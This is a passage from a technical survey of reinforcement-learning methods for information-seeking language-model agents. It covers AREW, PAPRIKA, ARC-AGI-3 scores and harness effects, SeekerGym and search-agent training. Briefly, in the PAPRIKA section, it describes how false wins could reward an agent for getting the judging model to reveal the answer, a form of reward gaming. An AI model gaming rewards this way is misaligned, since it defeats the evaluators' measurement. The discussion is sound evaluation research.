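The assumption that limits what an answer can add nearly assumes the conclusion, because it implies that an agent with poor belief tracking gains little from any question. The assumption could be false for very simple answers. An agent that usually updates its beliefs badly might still make good use of a patient's statement that they take isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug.

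The theorem limits how fast an agent can improve but does not rule out escape. If I and C could grow by at most 1% per update, raising them from 0.01 to 0.1 would take at least 231 updates, slightly more than the 200 in Zou and colleagues' main training runs. The 1% rate is illustrative, because they do not estimate the constants for a real model. The theorem makes the circular argument precise, but the evidence that real agents get stuck comes from the experiments.

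### AREW: moving credit between steps

The proposed remedy, AREW, adds a simple critique of each step. A question gets +1 if it elicited something useful and −1 if it did not. A belief update gets +1 if it moved in a good direction and −1 if it did not. A step without a critique gets 0.

RL programs already calculate an advantage Aₜ for each step. AREW replaces it with

Aₜ + λuₜ

where uₜ is 1/P for a step with a positive critique, −1/N for one with a negative critique and 0 for the rest. P and N are the numbers of positive and negative critiques in the episode, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

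Suppose an agent asks four questions, gets one useful reply and gives the wrong final answer. Plain RL might assign each question an advantage of −0.5, which discourages the good question as much as the bad ones. With λ = 0.6, AREW changes the useful question's advantage to −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and the others' to −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. Training now encourages the useful question even though the episode failed. The corrections add up to zero, so AREW moves credit between steps without changing the episode's total. The formula applies only if an episode contains both positive and negative critiques, so it doesn't help an agent whose steps are all bad.

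Critiques of questions are easy to obtain. In MediQ, for instance, a question counts as useful if the agent has not asked it before and the patient gives a real answer rather than "Unknown". Critiques of belief updates usually require the right answer, which the trainer has but the agent does not. MediQ is a partial exception, because it only checks that the belief changes at least as much after a real answer as it would have after "Unknown". This rewards the agent for responding to evidence, even if it responds incorrectly.

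FloDial, a set of troubleshooting conversations, has another imperfect critique, which scores a question +1 if the user says yes, 0 if the user says no and −1 if the user does not know. A "no" can rule out as many faults as a "yes", so this critique may favour questions whose answers the agent can already predict.

### What AREW improved

Zou and colleagues trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately on each task. The plain RL method was PPO. Scores are success rates in per cent, except in the two tasks where each question covers all the attributes. Scores in those two tasks are the average improvement in the estimate.

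| Task | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, plain PPO | Qwen, AREW for questions only | Qwen, AREW for both skills | Llama, plain PPO | Llama, AREW for both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 15.00 | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 54.67 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 2.67 | 30.52 | 39.62 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 61.28 |
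| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 4.20 | 32.03 | 42.10 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
| FloDial-Easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 44.33 |
| FloDial-Hard | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

The largest gains were on the preference task with three attributes per question, where Qwen's score rose from 18.33 to 80.33. Critiquing both belief updates and questions worked better than critiquing questions alone in 11 of 14 comparisons. The gains on MediQ were much smaller, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.67 there without this training, higher than every trained model.

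The results don't include a baseline agent that asks random questions. On the three-attribute task, Qwen's score for choosing informative questions was 0.049 after plain PPO and 0.834 with AREW. If the films' scores on different attributes were independent, one film would beat the other on all three in a quarter of randomly chosen pairs, making those questions uninformative. Random questions would therefore be informative about 75% of the time. Plain PPO apparently produced an agent that chose far worse than chance, and much of AREW's improvement may have come from correcting this. Comparing AREW with an agent that asks random questions but is trained to use the answers would show how much AREW's choice of questions adds.

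The measures of skill also closely resemble the critiques that AREW trains on, so they may exaggerate its effect. When GPT-5 judged the conversations with a separate set of criteria, the score for choosing questions in MediQ rose only from 0.275 to 0.335, while the original measure rose from 0.222 to 0.539. GPT-5 did find a large improvement in belief tracking, from 0.355 to 0.666.

### When the critiques are random

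Zou and colleagues tested AREW's tolerance of errors by flipping each critique with probability f. Their theory says that AREW's immediate effect on the choice of questions is proportional to 2a − 1, where a is the critiques' accuracy, with more weight on steps that matter more. Flipping changes the accuracy to a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f, so the effect becomes

(2a − 1) × (1 − 2f)

When f is 0.2, 60% of the effect should remain. When f is 0.5, every critique is a coin toss and nothing should remain.

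| Critiques flipped | Effect that should remain | Three-attribute preferences: score | Share of the gain kept | FloDial-Hard: score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3 | 100% | 36.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 40.0 | 35% | 30.3 | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 65.0 | 75% | 29.0 | 52% |
| 30% | 40% | 31.3 | 21% | 27.6 | 43% |
| 40% | 20% | 22.3 | 6% | 30.6 | 63% |
| 50% | 0% | 30.3 | 19% | 23.3 | 14% |

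Plain PPO scored 18.3 and 21.3 on these tasks. The theory describes one small update, so the final scores don't have to match it exactly. But it cannot explain why critiques that carried no information still raised the preference task score by 12 points. If that test had 300 cases, which seems likely from the scores, 12 points is more than three standard errors, so the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the gain.

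Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. The score was 25 points higher with 20% of the critiques flipped than with 10%, which makes no sense as an effect of flipping more critiques. Zou and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for this test. Random corrections may also have helped by stopping the agent from settling too early into a poor habit. Repeating the runs with plain PPO and with purely random critiques would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, a difference of 10 or 15 points on this task is weak evidence of any effect, though the rise from 18.33 to 80.33 is probably too large to be due to chance.

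Most of that rise also does not depend on AREW's formula. When Zou and colleagues simply added the same critiques to the reward, the agent scored 73.67. The formula's advantage was larger when 20% of the critiques were flipped. The agent then scored 65.00 with AREW and 32.33 with the critiques added to the reward, although variation between runs makes the size of this difference uncertain too.

### A customer-service test

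Zou and colleagues also tried AREW on the telecom problems in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which both the agent and a simulated customer can take actions. Over 70 steps of training with plain PPO, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model increasingly told the customer to make repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some problems, but those that required the agent's own tools remained hard. Training with AREW for the same number of steps changed this pattern.

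In a simpler version, where a 7-billion-parameter model controlled everything, AREW raised the reward substantially and greatly reduced tool-use errors. Its negative critiques marked malformed, failed or repeated actions. Many of its positive critiques marked steps that newly matched an action on the benchmark's list of expected actions. These matches give the trainer far more information than whether a question received a useful reply. The result is therefore good evidence for rewarding individual steps, but weaker evidence about learning to seek information.

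### Who judges whether an answer helped

Other researchers reward each question directly. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) prove in *ECHO* that a reward for the whole episode cannot always show which question was useful, because good and bad decisions can lead to the same total. They also construct tasks with d steps in which an agent that uses its belief always succeeds, while one that ignores it succeeds with probability at most 2^(1 − d), or about 6% for five steps.

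Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking yes-or-no questions. Its main reward for each question was the fraction of the remaining numbers that the answer ruled out. If the answer would be yes for a fraction p of the remaining numbers, the average reward is 2p(1 − p). A question that splits the numbers evenly earns 0.5, while guessing one number out of 100 earns about 0.02 on average. The trained model solved about as many games as frontier models did.

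A program calculates this reward from the exact list of remaining numbers, so the agent gets credit for a good question even if it can't yet use the answer. Some other methods use the agent's own belief. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes one for search agents that rewards the increase in the agent's probability of the correct answer. If the agent can't interpret what it finds, this reward will be small even when the question was good, and the circular problem returns. The paper's own method, CIGAsk, has a separate, frozen model judge how well each question elicited the missing fact, so the judgement doesn't depend on how well the agent in training understands the reply.

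### Acting on a belief

Asking good questions and forming accurate beliefs is not enough if the agent then ignores those beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process both images and text. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find an object, and before each action it writes down which cups could still hide it. The untrained models often guessed even after writing that several cups were still possible. Training with an outcome reward lowered their accuracy on average.

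When two cups remain, a guess earns the outcome reward half the time, while lifting one cup and then answering correctly earns it every time, minus a small penalty for delay. Outcome reward therefore favours lifting, but only if the agent uses what it sees, and each lucky guess reinforces guessing. Sin and colleagues instead compute the correct belief from the simulator's rules and reward each action according to whether it suits that belief. In the cup task, guessing scores about −7.4 whether or not it is correct, while lifting another cup scores 0.

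The method improved all three models on all three benchmarks, including two that the models had not seen in training. The gain came from gathering evidence for longer before answering. Before training, the models answered in 3% to 68% of the turns in which the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several possibilities, and after training this fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Their questions were no better, since each step yielded about as much evidence as before. Their written beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and their answers were no more accurate at a given level of evidence.

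This differs from self-locking, where the agents failed to ask informative questions or to learn from the replies. Sin and colleagues' agents could already do both well enough to benefit from gathering more information, and mainly had to learn not to answer while their own notes still allowed more than one answer. The method depends on a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule out those that conflict with the evidence. This is practical for cups and puzzles but much harder for a conversation with a real patient.

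## Exploring games the agent has not seen before

Sin and colleagues' training improved their models' performance on two benchmarks that the models had not seen before. But researchers usually train an agent on one kind of task and test it only on new items of the same kind, such as new digits or new patients. Such a test cannot show whether the agent has learned to gather information in general or only where to look in that task.

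Two projects test how well models explore unfamiliar games. PAPRIKA trains a small language model on text games, then tests it on a game left out of training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of mostly secret games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation uses them to test finished models, regardless of how developers trained them.

### Ten groups of text games

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, set four requirements for PAPRIKA's tasks. They had to use only text. They had to take several turns, so that the agent must use earlier replies to choose its next move. They had to hide some information, so that the agent must explore before it can finish. And they had to call for different strategies. The researchers built ten groups of tasks that met these requirements:

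| Group | What the agent must find | Turns | Source of replies | Training tasks won at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A secret topic | 20 | Language model | 84.0% |
| Guess my city | A secret city | 20 | Language model | 95.8% |
| Customer service | A remedy for a fault | 20 | Language model | 96.0% |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | 20 | Language model | 95.1% |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 | Program | 45.3% |
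| Cellular automata | The rule that updates a row of cells | 6 | Program | 73.7% |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 | Program | 38.9% |
| Battleship | Three ships, by firing only | 20 | Program | 39.8% |
| Minesweeper | Every square without a mine | 20 | Program | 46.6% |
| Bandit | The button that pays most often | 20, then an answer | Program | 100% |

The last column shows the share of tasks the model won at least once before this training. It had 100 attempts at each Mastermind task and 20 at each of the others.

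Programs reply reliably, but four groups of games need general knowledge, so GPT-4o-mini supplied the replies for those. It made mistakes, and frequently treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. In one game of Guess my city, the agent guessed Santiago de Cuba, and GPT-4o-mini told it that the answer was Camagüey. The agent repeated the name, and the game counted as a win. False wins like this could seriously harm training that favours quick wins, because getting GPT-4o-mini to reveal the answer is a very quick way to win.

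Tajwar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check for false successes in a separate conversation and discarded the games that failed the check. They then read 200 randomly chosen successes and found 3 still false.

### Training on better and worse games

The model, Llama-3.1-8B, played about 250,000 games in all, at a setting that made its choices unusually varied. Tajwar and colleagues first trained it to imitate its own successful games. Then, for each task, they paired its quickest success with a randomly chosen game that it had lost or had taken many more turns to win. They compared the two games using the score

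S(game) = β × Σₜ log[ π(aₜ | history) / π₀(aₜ | history) ]

Here aₜ is the agent's message at turn t, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. The score is positive if training has made the agent's messages in that game more likely, and negative if it has made them less likely. The replies from the environment do not count. Training maximises

log σ( S(better game) − S(worse game) ) + average log-probability of the better game

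where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The part with σ depends only on the difference between the scores, so training could increase it by making both games less likely, provided that the worse game became unlikely faster. The last term counteracts this by rewarding imitation of the better game.

The method is offline preference learning rather than online RL. The model plays its games before the update, so it doesn't learn from the consequences of its changed behaviour. Tajwar and colleagues chose this method because it takes less computation, but they expect online RL to produce larger gains.

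The method avoids the imitation gap because the player in every recorded game had to search for the answer. But it assigns credit to whole games, so it tends to discourage good questions in losing games, which is the problem AREW addresses.

Picking the best of 20 games also favors lucky games. In the bandit task, an agent that names one of the five buttons at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts, so a win is weak evidence of good exploration. In Minesweeper, the environment places the mines after the first move, so the better game may have had an easier board. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that their pairing is technically incorrect for this game, though they saw no significant effect on performance.

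The model learns little from a task if all its attempts turn out the same way. In a separate experiment on twenty questions, the researchers favoured topics from the difficulty level (easy, medium or hard) where the number of turns varied most relative to its average. After three rounds of playing and training, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen topics.

### What carried over

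After training on all ten groups, the model's average success rate across them rose by 47%, a relative increase equivalent to going from 40% to 59%. Tajwar and colleagues report using about 22,500 training trajectories, or recorded games, which matches the total of 17,181 successful games and 5,260 pairs. The trained model also generally needed fewer turns, which suggests that it asked better questions, though they did not report how much information each question gained.

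To measure transfer, the model was trained on nine groups of games and tested on the tenth. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate in the bandit task from 42.25% to 62.25%. The test used 400 games, four for each of 100 settings of the buttons, so the gain is too large to be due to the choice of test games. This is the most convincing case of transfer to a different kind of problem, because no other group involves estimating probabilities from random payouts.

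But 62.25% is a modest score. The best button gives a reward 60% to 70% of the time, and each of the others does so at most 40% of the time. If there are five buttons, as in the paper's example, an agent could press each one four times, name the one that gave the most rewards, and be right about 76% of the time without adapting its search. The trained model did worse, so it must still have been choosing its presses badly or misusing the results.

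Some of the improvement may also come from fewer formatting errors rather than better exploration. In the six groups with programmed replies, an answer in the wrong format counts as a loss. An agent that makes such an error on 2% of its turns would lose about 35% of its 21-turn bandit games for this reason alone. The other five groups require similar formatting, so training on them could reduce these errors and raise the bandit score. Counting format errors separately would show how large this effect is.

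When Tajwar and colleagues trained an agent without Mastermind, it improved only minimally at that game. One possible reason is that Mastermind's feedback is hard to interpret. Wordle gives feedback on each letter, while Mastermind gives only the number of digits in the right place and the number that are correct but misplaced. If a guess of 5789 has two digits in the right place, the agent has to work out which of six possible pairs they are. Practice at choosing guesses would not help much if the agent couldn't make this kind of inference.

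The gains might also have come just from practice with long conversations. Tajwar and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, and it did poorly on all the tasks. But they suspect that this training damaged the model, which weakens the evidence against this explanation.

### How new is a game left out of training?

Leaving one group out of training does not always remove the kind of search it requires, because another group may require it too. When twenty questions is the test, the agent still trains on Guess my city, and in both games it narrows down a secret by asking GPT-4o-mini about it. In both Wordle and Mastermind, the agent guesses a hidden string and uses feedback to refine its guess. A stricter test would leave out both games in such a pair.

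All the groups also present the problem in text, state the goal and explain the rules, and a real change of setting would remove these shared features. Llama's earlier training data probably included text about Wordle, Mastermind and Battleship, so PAPRIKA's training could have drawn out strategies the model had already learned. The model trained on all ten groups also beat the original at Wordle with words of 4 or 6 to 10 letters, but these games differ little from the five-letter version.

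The results therefore support transfer between text games with stated rules, though the amount of transfer varies. They don't show that the model could explore a game whose rules it had to discover.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether an agent can explore games it has not seen before. The foundation wrote 135 games for the benchmark. It published 25, set aside 55 for testing commercial models and kept the other 55 for a competition.

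At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of such grids if something moves. It then chooses one action. Depending on the game, it may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on any cell. The agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning.

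The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents' goals. To judge novelty, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

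The designers also screened out games that random play could win. A random player should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the first level, a tutorial, may be easier. This rule would have excluded a task like MHSB, which random touches could solve.

### Scoring exploration in actions

*ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. The score for a completed level is

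min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If h is 10, an agent that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, in order. An agent that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on each of those three levels, it scores 10%.

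The score counts experiments as actions but doesn't count thinking, so an agent can improve its score by reasoning at length about what it has already seen before it acts again. The score also combines the actions used to discover the rules with those used to apply them. To separate the two, the foundation estimated the fewest actions needed by a player who already understands the game, the equivalent of a known-state agent. The difference between this estimate and the best human first attempt shows how many actions people needed for exploration. The headline score doesn't separate the two for AI agents.

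A score of 100% is well above what most people would achieve. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for a level excludes anyone who failed to complete it. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026).

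### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Even an agent that completed only the opening level of each game, with three times as many actions as people, would have scored 0.7%. Two later models did no better: ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Scores then rose quickly:

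| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

All these scores are for secret games. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an account of results that the foundation released on 4 December. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave a slightly lower figure for Fable 5.2, 79%. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup, but a score so far above the standard one must come from the adapter. The same list gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%.

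### What the adapter changes

The two setups use the same games but differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

Bigio and Sanders showed in July that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. The standard setup at that time discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells at one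 character per cell.

ARC Prize responded that its standard setup leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It later began reporting scores both with and without those settings.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the effect at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup. In the standard setup, it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model that doesn't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that setup preserves.

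Memory limits therefore explain most of the points Astra lost in the standard setup, much as they explain the points Toh and colleagues' models lost when they could keep only written notes. Astra could explore well enough to win almost every game if it could keep track of what it had learned. The standard score measures how well it explores and takes notes, while the adapter score comes closer to measuring exploration and planning alone.

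Comparisons over time also have to use the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

### What a high score shows

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. An agent that tried everything could not do this, so Astra must have inferred the rules from a small number of observations. Its notes support this. In one game, it recorded which cells to click to shorten, lengthen or rotate coloured mechanisms, then listed the changes to make in order.

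The foundation tested the models on secret games, so they could not have earned these scores by memorising the public ones. Good results on public games can be misleading. Before launch, researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build a harness, the program that manages a model's memory and tools. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. One competition prizewinner also reported that tests on public games did not reliably predict scores on secret ones, according to ARC Prize (2026).

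Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, without any change to the model. This score is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

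It is less clear how much of the early difficulty came from the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini averaged 29 steps per level on these versions, and people averaged 47. Gemini may therefore have had trouble seeing what was in the grids. But short strings also use much less memory than grids of 4,096 cells, so the change could have helped in the same way as the adapter. The foundation argues that perception was not the main obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could almost master a game from the same grids once it had a suitable harness.

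It is even harder to tell from the scores how the models learned to explore. A model might have learned through RL on many unrelated tasks, or by practising on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. Keeping the games secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on games in the same format. The foundation tries to exclude systems built specially for the benchmark, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It already had reason to suspect that models had trained on its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours while solving one of them, even though the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

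Purpose-built systems can also score well on secret games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. This score is not directly comparable with the commercial models' scores because the competition uses a different set of secret games. Tufa Labs also came first in a smaller trial competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% with a network trained by RL to predict which actions would change the image. That agent learned to avoid useless actions but still had to reach a winning combination by chance.

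The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, so an agent can learn what a key does in that situation by pressing it once. It doesn't have to decide how many times to repeat an observation that might be misleading, as it would in the Tiger problem or PAPRIKA's bandit task.

PAPRIKA's scores are much lower, but its training data are public, and Tajwar and colleagues tested the same model before and after training. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison for Astra or Fable. To find out whether training in information gathering transfers to ARC-AGI-3, researchers would have to train a model on other kinds of search, with no grid games in the training data, and test it on the secret games before and after training.

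## Searching document collections and knowing when to stop

An agent searching a document collection gets no signal that it has finished, unlike an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, which gets a signal when it wins. The searching agent may therefore stop with half of the relevant material unread.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of search as a POMDP. The hidden state is the collection, which the agent can reach only through a search tool. An action is some reasoning followed by a query, and the observation is the passages the tool returns. Queries don't change the collection, only what the agent knows.

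The odour-tracking agents could compute their beliefs because they knew how likely a hit was at every distance from the source, but an agent searching documents has no such formula. If a query returns nothing, the collection may contain nothing on the subject, or the agent may have worded the query badly. If it returns five good passages, the agent still doesn't know whether there is a sixth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, point out that these failures produce no visible error. An agent that misses studies that disagree with the rest may wrongly report a scientific consensus, even though everything it found was accurate and relevant.

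### SeekerGym

Measuring what an agent has missed requires a list of everything it could have found. Kim and colleagues create this list by treating a long article as a complete account of its topic. They divided 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research into passages, with an average of 46 per article and 103 per survey. The agent reads the abstract and has to retrieve the rest. The agent's completeness score is the share of passages it retrieves by the end.

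An embedding model turns each query and passage into a list of numbers, and the agent receives every passage whose cosine similarity to its query exceeds 0.65. In one case, the agent searched for the acceleration time and weight of a Maserati MC12. The passage on acceleration scored 0.697, one on the car's body 0.628 and one on its engine 0.600, so the agent received only the passage on acceleration. With a threshold of 0.70 it would have received nothing, even though it was searching for the right information. Completeness therefore depends on how closely the agent's wording matches the text, as well as on whether it knows what to look for.

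Each agent has ten rounds of ten queries. Kim and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any of them for the task. They compared three kinds of record that a model could consult before writing its next queries:

- a full log of its queries and their results
- a list of the passages found, without repeats
- an "oracle" outline of the article, with the found passages in place and a marker wherever one is missing.

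The oracle reveals a section's title only after the agent has found a passage in that section, and it never reveals the contents of a missing passage. The table gives completeness as a percentage.

| Model | Wikipedia, full log | Wikipedia, passages only | Wikipedia, gaps shown | Surveys, full log | Surveys, passages only | Surveys, gaps shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 27.5 | 41.0 | 57.6 | 11.6 | 23.1 | 37.2 |
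| GPT-oss-120b | 24.2 | 38.5 | 52.8 | 13.4 | 22.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 30.2 | 42.5 | 50.8 | 13.9 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 19.1 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Judging by their averages for each topic, two other models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and GPT-4o-mini, retrieved about 42% and 29% of the Wikipedia passages from the list of passages alone. Kim and colleagues chose small commercial models to save money, so the strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

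Showing Qwen3-235B the gaps reduced the share of Wikipedia passages it failed to retrieve from 59% to 42%. It still missed that many even though it could see where each one belonged. An agent that knew the true state could copy each missing passage into a query and retrieve them all, so the oracle is not the upper bound that Kim and colleagues call it. The benchmark also has no low-end baseline, such as a fixed list of generic queries about history, design and reception, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap the models closed.

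The full log contains the most information, including which queries failed, yet it led to the worst results. Models that used it began to repeat their queries after a few rounds. But the choice of article explained 71% of the variation in completeness on Wikipedia, while the record and the model explained about 2% each. The models found 10% to 19% of the passages on biomedical topics and 40% to 68% of those on cars.

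### Can an agent tell how much it has missed?

SeekerGym's agents don't decide when to stop searching. Kim and colleagues instead gave each model random selections of an article's passages and asked it to estimate what fraction of the article they contained. All the models judged the same selections, so differences in their estimates do not reflect differences in how well they search.

The researchers then corrected the estimates with a method called conformal prediction. On half of the cases, they measured how far each estimate c′ was from the true completeness c, and chose q so that about 90% of these errors were no larger than q. For a new case, they report the range from c′ − q to c′ + q, which contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the model's estimates are poor, but the range is then wide.

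In the table, R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. The last column is 1 − q, the highest completeness that the lower end of the range could reach.

| Model | q, Wikipedia | q, surveys | R², Wikipedia | R², surveys | Highest lower end, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 54% |
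| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.21 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.53 | −0.43 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.72 | −1.55 | −1.41 | 26% |

These ranges are too wide to be very useful. True completeness was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 in the test cases, so a program that always output 0.5 would have a q of about 0.45. Only GPT-oss-120b clearly beat that. All the models overestimated completeness when they had almost nothing, and Gemini often rated a collection as nearly complete when most of it was missing.

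Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop once c′ − q reaches the level its user wants. But if the user wanted 80%, none of these agents would ever stop, because even an estimate of 100% from GPT-oss-120b guarantees only 62%. They did not test the rule in a live search, where two further problems could arise. Real agents find the easy passages first, so their collections differ from random selections. An agent that applies the rule after every round also gets ten chances to overestimate, while the 90% guarantee covers one estimate at a time.

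### The collection and the search engine used in training

Zhao and colleagues studied search agents trained with RL. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the 9,000 training questions require evidence from several documents. Many researchers train such agents on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that this copy lacked 295,331 of the documents that the question sets list as evidence, leaving 3,321 of the 9,000 questions without the evidence needed to answer them.

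These unanswerable questions can distort training. The training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a question affects training only if some attempts score higher than others. The agent trained only on final answers got 1,697 of the unanswerable questions right at least once, by guessing or from memory. For 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training rewarded differences that had little to do with finding evidence.

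When the researchers added the missing documents for training and tested on the completed collection, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the training method. The best and worst of the four methods were 4.9 points apart. After they removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of collection changed accuracy by at most about one point.

Zhao and colleagues changed the documents but kept the same search engine, while Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared search engines in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. An agent that received random passages during training soon learned not to search, and averaged 24.1% accuracy over seven question sets. With BM25, which matches words, the agent searched increasingly often and reached 35.2%. With E5, which compares meanings through embeddings, it searched in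 moderation and reached 43.0%.

Each of these agents was tested with the engine it had trained with, so its score reflects both what it learned and what that engine could find. Jin and colleagues also swapped engines after training. When tested with E5, the agent trained with BM25 and the agent trained with E5 both answered 42.4% of the 125 questions in Bamboogle correctly. With Google, they answered 49.6% and 56.0%, a difference of only eight questions. Most of BM25's disadvantage on this set therefore came from the engine available during the test. The swap did not include the agent trained on random passages, which had learned not to use its engine and would presumably gain little from a better one.

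*Harness-1* (2026) describes an agent that works with a program that stores candidate documents and evidence. The paper reports transfer to new question sets, with gains 2.2 times as large on the benchmarks furthest from the agent's training data. It attributes this to general operations, such as verifying a document before keeping it.

### Rewarding the answer or the search

Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome reward for a correct final answer with three methods that also give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in similar situations. Tree-GRPO branches new attempts from the middle of old ones and compares the branches. IGPO rewards each search according to how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Tags" and "JSON" are two formats for writing a query.

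| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.5 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | 45.2 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 38.1 |
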